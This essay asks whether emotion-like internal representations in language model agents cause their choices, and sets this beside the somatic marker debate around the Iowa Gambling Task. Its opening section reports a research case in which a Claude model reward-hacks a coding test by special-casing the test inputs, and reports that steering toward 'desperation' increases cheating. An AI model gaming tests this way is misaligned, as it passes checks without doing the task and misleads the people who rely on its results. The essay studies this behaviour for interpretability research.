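# Do affect-like internal states in language model agents actually steer their choices?

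## What would show that an emotion-like state steers a choice and does not just accompany it?

Language models learn from human writing, and in the process they form internal representations of emotion concepts such as desperation, calm and joy. Researchers can measure these representations while a model works, and artificially strengthening or weakening them often changes the model's behavior. It is much less clear whether the representations guide a model's choices when nobody interferes, or mostly rise and fall alongside choices that have other causes. Psychologists and neuroscientists have debated the same question about people for decades.

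In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) describe a coding session that shows the difficulty. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers fast enough to pass a set of tests, but one test had a time limit that no honest solution could meet. The model first tried Python's built-in sum function, which was too slow, and its further attempts also failed. Then it noticed that the numbers in the test lists all went up in regular steps, so a formula could give the total without adding them. It wrote code that checked for such lists and applied the formula, and the tests passed. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a score by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task.

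The researchers tracked an internal signal for desperation throughout. It stayed low during the first attempt, rose as the model kept failing, was high while the model considered the shortcut, and fell after the tests passed.

The signal was a decision input if it affected which option the model chose, and a by-product (philosophers say "epiphenomenal") if it accompanied the choice without affecting it. The record of the session is consistent with either, so it can't show whether the signal helped cause the cheating.

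### Measuring and changing a state inside a model

Psychologists use "affect" to mean emotions, moods and other states that vary in valence (how positive or negative they are) and arousal (how intense or activated they are). Panic and gloom both have negative valence, but panic has much higher arousal.

Using the word affect for a language model does not imply that the model feels anything. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) separates what a state is like for the system that has it from what the state causes, and notes that experiments on causes do not establish feeling. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) also do not require conscious feeling for a state to count as an emotion, but they do require more than an influence on output. They look for a broader reorganisation, such as the way fear narrows attention and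 speeds up decisions in people, and they do not see one in Claude. A state could fail their test and still make a model more likely to choose one option over another.

The coding model was working as a language model agent, meaning it ran code and read the results over several steps instead of giving one reply. A language model processes text as tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for the token, often thousands long, called an activation. These numbers act as coordinates, so an activation can point more or less strongly along a given direction. An emotion vector is a direction associated with one emotion concept. Researchers find it by comparing activations on text that conveys the emotion with activations on other text.

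Write h for an activation and v for an emotion vector scaled to length 1. Three operations then cover most of the experiments:

- A probe measures how far the activation points along the direction: h · v.
- Steering adds the direction while the model runs: h′ = h + s‖h‖v. The number s sets the strength as a fraction of the activation's own length, and a negative s subtracts.
- Ablation removes whatever component lies along the direction: h′ = h − (h · v)v. The model must carry on without it.

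The desperation signal in the coding session was a probe reading.

### Four ways to connect failure, desperation and cheating

Suppose first that failing tests makes a model more likely to cheat only because it raises the model's desperation. Then a model that stayed calm after failing would be no more likely to cheat than before.

In the common-cause picture, failure raises the desperation signal and separately makes cheating more likely. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues for this reading of similar episodes in a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. On her account, the model represents its situation, which changes from running out of options to having found a way through. The desperation signal falls because of that change and does not contribute to the hack.

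The choice may also come first. A model could settle on the shortcut internally before its words show it, and the desperation representation could then arise as the model prepares the kind of text a cornered programmer writes. This is somewhat plausible because Sofroniew and colleagues found that in later layers the emotion vectors reflect the emotion relevant to the upcoming words. The signal could therefore appear before the text reveals the shortcut but after the model has chosen it.

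The last possibility is a partial relay, in which desperation carries only a small part of the effect of repeated failure on the choice. Repeated failure is a reason to try something else even without desperation, so most of its effect may be direct. Sofroniew and colleagues write that emotion representations are certainly not the only causes of the behaviours they study. If this is right, a yes-or-no answer isn't useful, and one has to ask how much desperation steers the choice.

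### What correlation and timing can show

All four pictures predict that desperation and cheating will rise together, so a correlation between a probe's readings and cheating cannot show which picture is right. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) makes the general point with refusals. If an activation predicts whether a model will refuse a request, we can conclude that refusal is readable from that layer, but not that the activation causes the refusal, because an earlier layer might encode something else that produces both.

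A probe can read information from a model that the model barely uses. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026), two small Qwen models could apparently judge sentiment without most of the emotion information that a simple classifier could read from their activations. Using only scores on eight emotion directions, the classifier could tell positive tweets from negative ones about 89% of the time in one model and 91% in the other. The researchers then removed emotion components from the activations and asked the models themselves to judge the tweets. Accuracy fell by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than it did after random removals of matched size. On film reviews the extra loss was even smaller, and the team could not distinguish it from chance after correcting for the number of comparisons.

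Timing helps a little more. If desperation rises well before any trace of the shortcut appears, that counts against the view that the choice comes first. It doesn't rule out a common cause, since a barometer also falls before a storm without causing it. Peiris proposes testing whether internal features associated with reward hacking become active before, alongside or after the rise in desperation. If they come before or alongside, she concludes, desperation is a correlate and not a cause. That seems too quick, because the idea of a shortcut could occur early and desperation could still determine whether the model acts on it.

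### Turning the state up, and taking it out

Interventions provide stronger evidence because the experimenter sets the state, rather than the situation. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher David Lewis's definition of causal dependence, which requires that the effect would have occurred if the cause had, and would not have occurred if the cause had not. Stimulating the state tests the first condition, and removing it tests the second.

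Steering is the usual form of stimulation. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the desperation vector on impossible coding tasks, the model cheated more often, which shows that the state *can* change choices. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) defines an emotion vector as functional when adding it changes behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (2026) sets a stricter test, requiring both a readable signal and a steering effect, because a signal can be readable without having any influence. Yet a model could pass both tests and still make its everyday choices through some other mechanism.

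One reason is that steering can push an activation much further than it naturally moves. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied steering in two language tasks, turning verbs into the past tense and translating English words into Spanish. They chose settings where steering worked well. The pushes that worked were 77 times as large as the typical natural change in the activation in one model and 26 times as large in the other. Scaled down to natural size, they did very little. Neither task involves emotion, and emotion vectors may do better, but the result shows that successful steering doesn't necessarily recreate the state a model normally uses.

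Shih and colleagues also report a more convincing stimulation experiment. They trained a model to track a puzzle's state move by move, then altered its internal record of one state while leaving the written text alone. The model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When the experimenters swapped the next move, the answer changed to match, so later steps were using the edited value as the puzzle's current state. A comparable finding for desperation would need an edit of ordinary size whose effects varied with the situation in the way desperation's effects should.

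Removing the state tests whether choices depend on it. If ablating desperation does not change the rate of cheating after failed tests, the simple relay looks wrong. If the rate falls, the state probably matters, provided that the ablation has not just damaged the model. To check for such damage, Khan and colleagues compared their removals with random ones that disturbed the activations by the same amount. A null result does not rule out a role for the state, because a network may carry the same information along other directions and use those instead. Removing desperation is also different from making the model calm. As Mueller and colleagues note, experimenters may replace a component with its average over many inputs, with its value on another input, or with zero, which may be a value that the model never produces on its own.

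### How much of the ordinary effect passes through the state

Mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate state. Its standard definitions come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) uses the example of a drug that gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease, so the drug acts partly directly and partly through the aspirin. For the coding agent, pressure from failed tests corresponds to the drug, and desperation corresponds to the aspirin.

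Let Y(pressure, state) be the probability of cheating. Pressure is 0 or 1. D₀ is the level that desperation reaches by itself without pressure, and D₁ is the level it reaches under pressure. Then:

- Total effect = Y(1, D₁) − Y(0, D₀)
- Direct effect = Y(1, D₀) − Y(0, D₀)
- Indirect effect = Y(0, D₁) − Y(0, D₀)

The direct effect is how much pressure changes the agent's choice while the experimenter holds desperation at its calm level. The indirect effect is how much the choice changes without any pressure when the experimenter sets desperation to the level that pressure would have produced.

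The figures in this example are invented:

| Run | Pressure | Desperation | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | No | Its own calm level (D₀) | 10% |
| Pressured | Yes | Its own raised level (D₁) | 40% |
| Pressured, state held | Yes | Held at the calm level (D₀) | 34% |
| Strongly steered | Yes | Far above D₁ | 70% |

Pressure raises cheating by 30 points. With desperation held at its calm level, pressure still raises cheating by 24 points. Desperation mediates the other 6 points, or 20% of the total effect.

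We can't infer those 6 points from the 70% in the last row, because the steered run measures what happens at a level of desperation that pressure never produces. Strong steering could produce the same 70% if the held run had come out at 40%, with none of the ordinary effect passing through desperation, or at 10%, with all of it passing through.

Direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. The drug without aspirin does not help him, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone does not help him either, the indirect effect is also zero, yet the drug and aspirin together cure him. Desperation might work similarly, affecting the choice only when there is a failing test to get around. Pearl's general rule is that the total effect equals the direct effect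 minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, here from pressure back to no pressure. In the invented example, that is 24 − (−6) = 30. Calming the state while the pressure stayed on would therefore remove 6 points, but adding desperation to a session without pressure need not add the same amount.

Researchers can carry out the held run on a language model. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought the method to language models in a study of gender bias, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). They changed "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" and measured how the odds of "he" against "she" shifted. They then repeated the comparison with single components held at their old values or set to their new ones. In this technique, also called activation patching, researchers save activations from one run and insert them into another (*Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry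 over from Text to Speech*, 2026).

Running the experiment is easier than being sure that the edit changes only desperation. For that reason, Joshi and colleagues are much more guarded about claims that a particular output *would have* been different. Agents add another difficulty because they reread what they have written. A complaint about an unfair test at step three can carry desperation forward to step ten, even if the experimenter holds the internal state at calm from step four onwards. Anyone who reports a mediated share for an agent therefore has to state at which steps the state was held and whether the agent's own earlier words count as part of the mediated route.

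Researchers cannot put the same person through the same decision twice, once with the body's reaction and once with that reaction held at its resting level and everything else unchanged. To test the somatic marker hypothesis, the theory that bodily signals guide human decisions, they had to rely on correlations, timing and the effects of injury.

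## Do bodily signals guide people's choices in the Iowa Gambling Task?

The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed the somatic marker hypothesis to explain why a group of patients at the University of Iowa made poor decisions after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes people who had been intelligent and successful but could no longer plan a working day or choose suitable friends. They lost money and social standing because of their decisions. Yet they scored normally on tests of IQ, memory, language and logic, and in the laboratory they still knew how people ought to behave.

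Their emotions had changed too. Damasio's team showed people emotionally charged pictures, such as mutilated bodies, and measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. Healthy people and people with damage elsewhere in the brain responded to these pictures but hardly at all to landscapes. The ventromedial patients responded normally to a loud noise or a deep breath, so their sweat glands worked, but the meaning of the disturbing pictures no longer produced a response. Damasio suspected that this loss of emotion caused their bad decisions.

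### How an option acquires a marker

Suppose someone lends money to a charming acquaintance who never repays it. According to Damasio, the experience leaves memories of the facts in many parts of the brain, and a link in the ventromedial cortex between that kind of situation and the emotional state that went with it. The link can set off the emotion again but does not contain it.

When another acquaintance asks for a loan, the person recalls relevant facts and imagines what might happen. At almost the same moment, the link triggers the old emotional state through structures such as the amygdala. Brain areas that represent the body then take on that state's pattern. Because this pattern occurs together with the imagined loan, it marks the loan as bad. The person may notice it as unease, or it may bias the decision unnoticed. *Unconscious knowledge* (2011), a survey of research on what people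 know but can't explain, treats the theory as the scientific version of a "gut feeling".

In this theory, markers help a person reason by removing some options early and highlighting others, which leaves fewer to compare. Without markers, Damasio argues, all options look nearly equal and the person has to reason through every one, which is slow and ignores much of what they have learned from experience.

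The bodily pattern can arise in two ways. In the "body loop", the heart, gut, muscles or skin change and the brain registers the change. In the "as-if body loop", the brain produces the pattern without involving the body. Damasio believes that the body loop came first in evolution and that people may now use the as-if loop more often.

The as-if route matters for testing the theory because electrodes on the skin can detect only the body loop. Sweating before a bad choice counts in the theory's favour, but if a person chooses well without sweating, a defender can say that the marker took the as-if route.

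Edmund Rolls, a neuroscientist and longstanding critic, thinks the body does not play the role the theory gives it. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he calls the theory a weakened version of the James–Lange theory, the nineteenth-century view that emotional feelings depend on feedback from the body. In Damasio's version, decisions normally depend on such feedback. The brain has to evaluate a reward or punishment before the body can react to it, so it is unclear what sending the signal through the body adds. Damasio answers that animals already had a system for steering them away from danger, and he suspects that it evolved to guide social and intellectual choices as well.

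### Four decks of cards

The patients passed every standard test, so the Iowa group needed a task that the patients would fail. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced one, later called the Iowa Gambling Task, in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (1994). A player receives $2,000 in play money and picks cards one at a time from four decks, trying to make as much profit as possible. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. The player may switch decks at any time and does not know that the game will stop after 100 cards.

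| Deck | Pays per card | Paid over ten cards | Penalties over ten cards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $1,000 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,000 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | $500 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $500 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B therefore lose $25 a card on average, and decks C and D gain $25.

Bechara and colleagues tested 44 healthy people, a patient called E.V.R., and six other patients with similar brain damage and trouble in life. The healthy players tried all the decks, leaned at first towards A and B, and then moved to C and D. The patients also tried all the decks but kept going back to A and B. Nine people with damage in other parts of the brain played like the healthy group, although several had poor memories. Healthy players improved with repetition, but E.V.R. did no better when he played again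 a month later, the day after that, or six months on.

After drawing a big penalty from a deck, the patients avoided it for a few cards, as healthy players do, but returned to it sooner. From this and other results, the Iowa group concluded that the patients could imagine future outcomes but that these outcomes were not marked as positive or negative.

### Sweating before a bad choice

In 1996 the group repeated the game with electrodes on the players' skin. Damasio reports that healthy players began to show large skin conductance responses in the four seconds or so before they took a card from a bad deck. These anticipatory responses grew as the game went on, and players showed no comparable responses before taking cards from the good decks. The ventromedial patients never developed anticipatory responses, although they responded normally after losing money. Patients with damage to the amygdala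 also play badly, and *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens, 2025) reports that they do not respond even to wins and losses.

Damasio himself stated an obvious alternative explanation. Players might work out that decks A and B are bad, and this knowledge might make them both avoid those decks and sweat when they reach for one. The sweating would then be a by-product of the knowledge and would not guide their choices.

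The next experiment addressed that possibility. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, tested ten healthy people and six patients. They paused the game after 20 cards and then after every ten, and asked the players to tell them all they knew about the game and how they felt about it. They used the answers to divide each player's game into stages:

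- In the pre-punishment stage, the player had not yet met a loss.
- In the pre-hunch stage, the player had lost money but reported no idea of what was going on.
- In the hunch stage, which healthy players reached by about card 50, the player suspected that A and B were riskier.
- In the conceptual stage, which many reached by about card 80, the player could explain why A and B were bad in the long run.

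The group reported that healthy players began to sweat before risky choices and to choose better while they were still in the pre-hunch stage. Three of the ten healthy players never reached the conceptual stage but still chose well. Three of the six patients reached it and correctly described the good and bad decks, but they kept choosing badly and didn't sweat beforehand.

These results carried so much weight because they seemed to rule out the possibility that knowledge of the decks produced both the sweating and the better choices, since players apparently had no such knowledge yet. The abstract of *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* describes a nonconscious biasing step that comes before reasoning and uses different brain systems. The three patients knew the right strategy but did not follow it, which also suggested that knowledge is not enough without the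 bias. But the argument depends on the players' ignorance, and the evidence for that was that they had said little in reply to two very general questions.

### What players knew, and when

People often know more than they volunteer. They may be unsure of a guess, or not realise that the experimenter wants to hear it. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, therefore had 20 students answer a detailed questionnaire as they played the game, at the same points at which Bechara and colleagues had asked their questions. Another 20 students answered the original questions.

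On the questionnaire, players rated each deck and named the one they would choose if they had to keep to it for the rest of the game. They also estimated each deck's average result, how much it paid, how often it produced a loss and how large the losses were. From the last three answers, Maia and McClelland could calculate the average result that a player's beliefs implied. For example, if a player thinks that deck B pays $100 a card and produces a $1,250 loss on one card in ten, the implied average is 100 − 0.1 × 1,250 = −$25 a card, which is the deck's true average.

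Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice, counting a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks that had done best for that player so far. The order of the cards is fixed, and the bad decks start well. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* (Chiu and Lin, 2007) prints the original sequence, and adding up the first eight cards of each deck gives a net gain of $800 for deck B, $400 for deck D, $250 for deck C and $150 for deck A, so a player who favours deck B at that point is following the evidence.

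At every pause from card 20 onwards, most players knew which decks were doing best, and their answers showed this more reliably than their choices did. Almost everyone who was choosing well could also justify the choice with figures. Only two players repeatedly chose well without such figures. One of them seemed to be picking at random, and the other explained her preference adequately in words. The longer questionnaire did not appear to teach people the game, because the two groups' choices did not differ significantly overall.

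In the group that answered the original questions, Maia and McClelland reproduced the significant 1997 findings that players chose well in the hunch and conceptual stages. They point out that the crucial finding, good choices in the pre-hunch stage, was not statistically significant even in the 1997 data.

In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis: some questions and answers* (2005), Bechara, Tranel and the Damasios replied that the theory requires emotional signals to assist reasoning, whether or not the person is aware of them, but does not require them to work in the absence of knowledge. Damasio had already written in 1996 that his interpretation held for both conscious and unconscious signals. Verweij, Senior and colleagues' *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* (2015), a defence of bringing neuroscience into social theory, sets out the criticisms and the reply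 that none of them is fatal.

The theory survives with this reply but loses its best supporting argument. If players may already know about the decks when they start to sweat, that knowledge could again be the cause of both the sweating and the choice. Maia and McClelland note that being able to report a reason for a choice does not show that the reason produced it. They do not claim to have ruled out unconscious influences, only that the data can be explained without them.

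Some patients knew the right strategy but did not follow it. Bechara and colleagues took this as evidence that knowledge may be insufficient without bodily biases. Maia and McClelland offer another explanation. In a healthy brain, knowledge might both guide the choice and cause the sweating, with both effects passing through the ventromedial cortex. Patients with damage there would then know the right strategy but neither follow it nor sweat, even if sweating does not help people choose.

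### Whether sweating distinguishes good from bad

A marker must have valence to mark an option as good or bad. Skin conductance mostly reflects arousal, and people sweat when they are hopeful as well as when they are afraid.

In the original decks, the bad options are also the more volatile ones. A card from deck B brings a net gain of $100 or a net loss of $1,150, while a card from deck D brings a net gain of $50 or a net loss of $200. Players might therefore sweat before choosing deck B because a lot of money is at stake, whatever they expect to happen. Tomb and colleagues tested this in 2002 with a version in which the good decks had the larger swings. As Maia and McClelland report, players now sweated more before choosing from the *good* decks and still chose them more often. The sweating followed the size of the possible outcomes and did not deter players from choosing those decks.

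Hanna Damasio, Bechara and Antonio Damasio replied in the same year that the skin response could reflect a negative bodily state in the original game and a positive one in the modified game. This is possible because, in their theory, bodily markers can draw people toward a choice as well as away from it. But if both states produce the same rise in sweating, players need something else to tell them apart. Maia and McClelland observe that the Iowa group had not produced any other bodily measure that distinguished the two states.

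Heart rate might be one of the signals that guide choices. In a 2004 study by Crone and colleagues, which used a similar game, players who did well had a slower heart rate and stronger skin responses before choosing from bad decks than before choosing from good ones. Those who did moderately or badly showed neither difference. A slowing heart together with sweating is a more specific signal than sweating alone. But this is still a correlation between bodily responses and success, and the successful players might well have responded this way because they understood the game.

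### Another explanation for the patients' failure

The early success of deck B suggests a simpler explanation for why the patients do badly. Like everybody else, they may learn that the deck pays well, but then have trouble giving it up.

There was independent evidence that patients with frontal damage have trouble adjusting when a rule changes. In a 1994 experiment by Rolls and colleagues, people saw two patterns on a touch screen and learned to touch only one of them. Then the experimenters switched the rule. Patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes could say that the rule had changed, but they kept responding in the old way. Bechara and colleagues objected that these patients' damage extended further to the side than the damage in their own patients. Fellows and Farah then found that patients whose damage was confined to the ventromedial area also learned the first rule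 normally but had difficulty with the switch.

In a study published in 2005, Fellows and Farah kept the amounts in each deck the same but moved the losses so that decks A and B no longer looked attractive at the start. According to Maia and McClelland, patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage then played about as well as healthy people.

A defender of markers could reply that their purpose is to change people's minds about a deck. On this view, the $1,250 loss should mark deck B as bad, but the mark doesn't last in the patients, which would explain why they avoid the deck for a few cards and then return. This is a reasonable account of the original game, but it fits the reordered game less well, where the payoffs are just as uncertain and nobody can calculate them exactly. Damasio had argued that markers are especially useful under such conditions, so people without them should have struggled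 there too. The result is compatible with the theory if markers mainly overturn earlier preferences, but that is a much smaller role than the one he gave them.

The Iowa group had tested its own variation, in which the penalties came immediately and the rewards were delayed. The patients again did badly, which was evidence against the idea that they were simply greedy for rewards or indifferent to losses. But the better decks in that version presumably look worse at first, so someone who has difficulty revising first impressions would also do badly.

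The claim that the task depends specifically on the ventromedial cortex has also weakened. The 1994 comparison group played normally, and it included people with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area on the upper side of the frontal lobe that is important for holding information in mind. Later studies, including Fellows and Farah's, found that dorsolateral damage can also impair play. Latibeaudiere and colleagues describe the evidence on this area as mixed.

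### What healthy players learn

All these arguments assume that healthy people come to prefer the decks with better long-run results. Chiu and Lin question even this assumption, and think players mainly notice how often a deck loses.

Decks B and D each produce one loss in ten cards, and deck A produces five. Deck C also has five penalties in its first ten cards, but each $50 penalty cancels the $50 the card pays. Over 40 cards, deck C produces a net loss on about one draw in eight. Players could therefore prefer deck C to deck A just because it produces net losses less often.

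To separate how often a deck loses from its long-run value, Chiu and Lin roughly doubled the amounts and turned the break-even cards in deck C into visible losses, while keeping the totals at −$250 and +$250 per ten cards. Forty-eight students played this version twice, picking 100 cards each time. They strongly preferred B and D, the decks that seldom lose, and the long-run result had no significant effect on their choices in either game. When asked afterwards how they would distribute another 200 picks, the students still favoured B and D.

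This result extends beyond one modified version of the task. Latibeaudiere and colleagues cite a review in which 13 of 17 studies found that people chose the bad deck B as often as the good deck D. They also describe models in which players stay with a deck after a win and leave it after a loss. These models fit people's choices about as well as some models in which players gradually learn each deck's value.

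But when the Iowa group turned gains into losses and losses into gains in one variant, most healthy people still came to prefer the decks with the better final outcome. In the standard game, healthy groups also usually shift towards C and D over time. People probably favour both good final outcomes and infrequent losses. This complicates studies of sweating, because they usually score a player by the number of cards from C and D minus the number from A and B. Someone who settles on deck B because it seldom loses gets a bad score, whatever signals led them there.

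### How strongly sweating goes with success

*Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) reports two meta-analyses covering 20 studies that measured skin conductance in healthy people during the task, with 1,364 participants in total.

The first analysis covered 15 studies and 1,147 people, and tested whether players with stronger anticipatory responses also chose more cards from the good decks. In 14 of these studies, the measure was how much more a person sweated before choosing from bad decks than from good ones. The combined correlation was r = .22, with a 95% confidence interval from .17 to .27. This means the two measures shared about 5% of their variation (the correlation squared). Simonovic and colleagues found no sign that missing unpublished studies had inflated this result.

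The second analysis covered eight studies and 678 people and tested the more basic claim that players sweat more before choosing from bad decks than from good ones. The combined effect was only r = .10, with an interval from .04 to .16, and it is fragile. Two studies with 12 students each reported very large differences, of .73 and .77, while four others found no reliable difference. The pattern of results suggested that null findings had gone unpublished, and Simonovic and colleagues calculated that 26 such studies would make the effect non-significant. A single Italian study of 445 people supplied about two-thirds of the weight in the combined result.

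The correlation of .22 doesn't settle the dispute, because three different explanations predict a positive correlation. If markers guide choices, people with stronger markers should choose better. If knowledge causes both sweating and good choices, people who understand the decks sooner should sweat more before the bad ones and also avoid them more. Choosing well might also lead to sweating, since a player who has nearly abandoned deck B may feel a greater risk when going back to it.

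The size of the correlation doesn't settle whether bodily signals guide choices either. Critics can argue that 5% leaves little role for these signals, while defenders can reply that skin conductance is a crude measure of markers, that it misses the as-if loop altogether, and that random error makes correlations smaller. Measurement in these studies was indeed uneven. Researchers counted responses in windows ranging from five to ten seconds, only two studies reported controlling the room temperature, and the response to one card can overlap with the response to the next. Simonovic and colleagues think their analysis may underestimate the true relationship, but they also write that the marker may be a correlate of good performance rather than a cause of it.

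Some individual studies are more informative than the average because they recorded when players learned. Fernie and Tunney, in 2013, found that 32 postgraduates learned to choose well after about 40 cards and knew enough about the decks to guide their choices, yet did not sweat differently before choosing from good and bad decks. So a difference in sweating isn't necessary for success, although the as-if route could still explain it. Guillaume and colleagues, in 2009, found that both sweating and explicit knowledge were associated with better play. Suzuki and colleagues, in 2003, found no link between anticipatory sweating and performance. The skin's response *after* a card seemed to matter more, which would fit a signal that helps people learn from losses better than one that warns them in advance.

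Hinson and colleagues came closer to an intervention in 2006 by having players hold emotional words in memory while choosing. Pleasant words improved the choices and unpleasant words made them worse, which suggests that an affective state can influence decisions in this game. But in one of their experiments, differences in skin conductance appeared only after players had learned to choose well, so the sweating that researchers record may come too late to contribute.

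One study in the collection, by Miu and colleagues in 2012, used mediation analysis. They tested 135 students with different variants of a gene that affects the brain chemical serotonin, and concluded that anticipatory skin responses mediated the gene's effect on performance. They estimated this from the students' natural responses, without holding those responses at a fixed level. If carriers of one variant also learned the decks faster, their knowledge could have raised both their skin responses and their scores, which would have appeared in the analysis as mediation by the skin responses.

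Later studies have mostly refined the measurement. Merchán-Clavellino, Salguero-Alcañiz and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Making Profile of Positive and Negative Anticipatory Skin Conductance Responders*, let 29 students take as long as they liked over each card. On average, the 15 who sweated more before bad decks took 12 more cards from the good decks than from the bad ones, while the 14 who sweated more before good decks took about two fewer from the good decks than from the bad. The researchers grouped the students after the game, based on their skin responses, so the result is again a correlation, and the sample is small.

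Latibeaudiere and colleagues recommend recording electrical activity from the scalp, which shows the timing of brain activity far more precisely than sweat does. In a version of the game suited to this method, the computer offers one deck at a time and the player takes a card or passes, so researchers can separate the player's evaluation of a deck from the decision and from the reaction to the result. In an experiment with 57 people, the brain already responded more strongly to bad decks than to good ones during the evaluation stage. This difference comes early enough to influence the choice, but it could reflect what the player knows about the deck as easily as how the player feels about it.

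If knowledge and feeling develop together, as they seem to in most players, measuring their timing more precisely will not separate their effects. Researchers need to change a person's bodily state without changing what the person knows, or study people whose brains receive little feedback from the body but whose prefrontal cortex is intact.

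## What happens to people's choices when a feeling is blocked, fixed or explained away?

Pure autonomic failure is a rare disease that damages the nerves controlling sweating, heart rate and blood pressure. Patients largely lose the bodily responses that the Iowa group recorded before bad choices, but they do not have the frontal brain damage of the Iowa patients. If good choices in the gambling task depend on those responses, people with this disease should play badly.

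Heims and colleagues (2004), in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback of autonomic responses*, gave the task to six of them. They chose from the good decks more often than healthy people did. A small deficit could easily go undetected in a group of six, but it is harder to explain the patients' better performance that way. The patients also recognised emotional facial expressions and worked out other people's thoughts as well as the comparison group. They scored worse only on a test of attributing emotions, which may depend more on a person's own feelings.

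Spinal cord injury blocks a different route from the body to the brain. North and O'Carroll (2001), in *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage*, tested people with complete injuries at the sixth vertebra of the neck, which stop the cord from carrying signals from most of the body. The patients' card choices and winnings did not differ significantly from those of matched healthy people.

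### How the theory survives these results

Both teams suggested ways to reconcile their findings with the somatic marker hypothesis. North and O'Carroll point out that bodily signals could still reach the brain through hormones and the vagus nerve, which runs from the heart and gut to the brain without passing through the spinal cord. Heims and colleagues note that their patients fell ill late in life, after decades of making decisions, so their brains may have learned to simulate the missing responses through the as-if route.

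There is some evidence that the vagus nerve plays a role. In 2004, Martin and colleagues studied people who had nerve stimulators implanted to treat epilepsy. Each person played the game twice, and the device secretly stimulated the nerve during one of the games. Players moved from the bad decks to the good ones with stimulation, and from good to bad without it. But their overall scores did not differ, so this is weak support. The Iowa group also reported in 1998, only in a conference abstract, that 20 people with peripheral neuropathy, which reduces feedback from the body's nerves, played slightly worse than healthy people.

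The as-if explanation also has problems. In 2003, Critchley and colleagues scanned 15 people with pure autonomic failure and found less grey matter in the insula and the anterior cingulate, two areas that help the brain represent and regulate the body. If the as-if loop runs through these areas, the disease may have weakened it too. Bechara has also suggested that people use the body loop when outcomes are uncertain and the as-if loop when outcomes are predictable. Outcomes in the gambling task are supposed to be uncertain, so on his account these patients should have needed the body loop, which they had lost.

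No experiment can block every signal from a living person's body and also stop the brain from simulating them. The patient studies show that people can play this game well without normal sweating or heart responses, and without feedback through the spinal cord. They do not show that people can play it well without affect, because a brain may evaluate a deck as bad without signals from the body.

### When people believe that their mood cannot change

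Other experiments change what people believe about their feelings without altering the body. They address a problem the psychologist Alice Isen raised in the 1980s. If a sad person behaves differently from a contented one, the sadness may have produced the behaviour, or the person may be trying to stop feeling sad.

Manucia, Baumann and Cialdini found a way to separate these possibilities in 1984. Earlier studies had shown that sad people are often more willing to help others. The researchers put people into a happy, neutral or sad mood and gave them an inactive pill. They told some of them that the pill would keep their mood from changing for about an hour. Then they gave everyone a chance to help.

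Sad people helped the most when they thought their mood could change. Among those who thought their mood was fixed, sad people helped the least. They were presumably just as sad, but helping no longer offered any relief. Happy participants helped more than neutral ones whether or not they thought their mood was fixed, so they do not seem to have been helping to stay happy.

Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2007), in *How Emotion Shapes Behavior*, describe several experiments that used the same idea, which they call mood freezing:

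- Bushman, Baumeister and Phillips (2001) insulted people to make them angry. The insult made people more aggressive, but not if they had taken a pill that they thought would freeze their mood. The increase also occurred only among people who believed that venting anger would make them feel better.
- Tice, Bratslavsky and Baumeister (2001) found that sad people ate more cookies, unless the experimenters had told them that eating would not change their mood.
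- The same team found that upset people put off work only when they thought that doing so might cheer them up. They delayed when the distraction was fun but not when it was boring.

A pill that makes people think their mood is fixed might also make them suspect that the drug is responsible for how they feel, which could lead them to ignore the feeling. This objection does not apply to the cookie experiment, where the experimenters simply told people that eating would not help. A more serious limitation is that Baumeister was an author of both the theory and most of these follow-up studies supporting it. The underlying effects are also unsettled. *The Impact of Incidental Emotion on Prosocial Behavior* (2025), a meta-analysis of how unrelated emotions affect helping, notes that earlier studies had found inconsistent effects.

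If these experiments are right, sadness still affects what people do. Without it, they would have helped less and eaten fewer cookies, so sadness is a decision input by the definition used for the coding agent. It gives people a reason to act, but they act only if they think doing so will make them feel better.

### When people blame the feeling on something else

A feeling can also serve as evidence. Someone who feels gloomy while thinking about their job may conclude that the job is going badly. If they then realise they slept poorly, the gloom is weaker evidence about the job, although they feel no better.

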